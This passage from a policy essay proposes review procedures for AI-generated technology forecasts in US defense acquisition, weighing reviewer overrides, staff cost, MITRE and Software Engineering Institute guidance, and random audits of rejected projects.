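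A reviewer who overrides the model must state the new probability, the fact that justifies it, the fact's source, whether the model already had it, and what early result would count against the change. A reviewer who accepts the model's forecast must also give a reason. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that when organizations demand extensive justification only for departing from a machine's recommendation, disagreement becomes burdensome and people may stop challenging the machine. They also cite an experiment in which people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance than when they had no accountability. An office should therefore judge reviewers on their scores over many forecasts, rather than on completed forms or a single outcome such as one late battery.

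Suppose the machine gives the battery a 70% chance, the program reviewer's final estimate is 68%, and the outside reviewer drops to 32% after learning that the supplier is in serious financial trouble. With a threshold of 67%, the file goes to the decision authority. Averaging the three figures would hide the real question of whether the supplier can survive. The authority could ask for the supplier's accounts and fund the shorter-range design in the meantime.

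If each reviewer needs half a day for the first estimate and the remaining work takes another day, one file takes about two working days of staff time. Forty files a month would require four full-time people.

### What MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute recommend

Existing advice for acquisition staff covers training and the introduction of tools more than the order of review. In October 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, held a symposium on AI in acquisition with an institute of the National Defense Industrial Association. *Accelerating the Future* (Novak, Bouffard and Miles, 2025) draws on that symposium for its recommendations, which are mainly about contracting. It recommends that AI advise officials and never make binding choices, and that agencies begin with low-risk pilots, collect agreed measures of performance, and have someone independent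 evaluate the results. It also suggests that the Defense Acquisition University could create a certification in AI for acquisition staff, with practice in simulations.

These steps would support the procedure above, especially the practice files and the scoring. Novak and colleagues also worry that people who hand over a task will lose the skill to judge it, and having reviewers make their own estimates would help preserve that skill. Their suggestion that certification could be mandatory is harder to put into practice, because they also note that contracting staff rarely have time for a course on a tool and want new tools to need minimal training.

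Disagreement is clearest over how much oversight a forecast needs. Novak and colleagues rate potential oversight as "Low" for demand forecasting and for forecasts of cost and schedule risk, but "High" for drafting requirements, though they call these ratings initial estimates that need further analysis. A low rating may suit a forecast of next month's office supplies, where staff can soon correct an error, but it does not suit a battery forecast that determines a program baseline, where an error may go unnoticed for years.

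In *Augmenting Intelligence*, Smith (2025) presents guidance from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on buying AI tools for uses that include forecasting. Smith advises buyers to measure how well their present process works, ask staff what could go wrong, and let the people who will use a tool try it in their normal setting. Buyers should drop the tool if those users can't tell whether it is working. After purchase, the organization should monitor the tool continuously and give users a way to report failures.

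Trials with users could reveal that a display is confusing or that the model ignores contrary evidence, but not whether its ten-year forecasts are accurate, because users see no outcomes during the trial. Planted errors and early tests would fill part of that gap. In May 2025, Smith also advised against using large language models for forecasting. That advice now looks too broad because AI systems have since done well on short-term questions, but it remains a reasonable caution for long-range technology forecasts without a track record.

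### The cost in speed

Officials who want faster acquisition can object that these review steps recreate the bureaucracy they are trying to remove. Novak and colleagues cite a GAO finding that the department took 309 days on average to award complex service contracts, and they describe an already stretched workforce. Two more reviewers and another form could worsen both problems. In its AI strategy, the department also treats delay as a greater risk than imperfect AI.

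An office can reserve the full procedure for commitments that are expensive or hard to reverse. One week is less than 0.2% of a 12-year program, and two days of staff time costs very little compared with a possible $150 million loss. A week is about 4% of the time available on the fast pathway, where a program may have only six months to start production. Even then, the office could do the first estimates while engineers run tests, so the review need not delay anything unless it reveals a disagreement.

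Program offices would have a reason to call every commitment reversible, so someone else should set the rule in advance for which ones count as hard to reverse. The rule could depend on the money already committed and the cost of switching to another design. Milestone B for the aircraft would count as hard to reverse, while a small study of several battery chemistries probably would not.

Cheap early decisions still need some review because they determine which technologies reach the expensive ones. In the example where a model rejects 190 of 200 battery projects each month, an analyst could reopen five randomly chosen rejected files a month, which would take two and a half days. If the model had wrongly rejected one project in ten, six months of these checks would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mistake.
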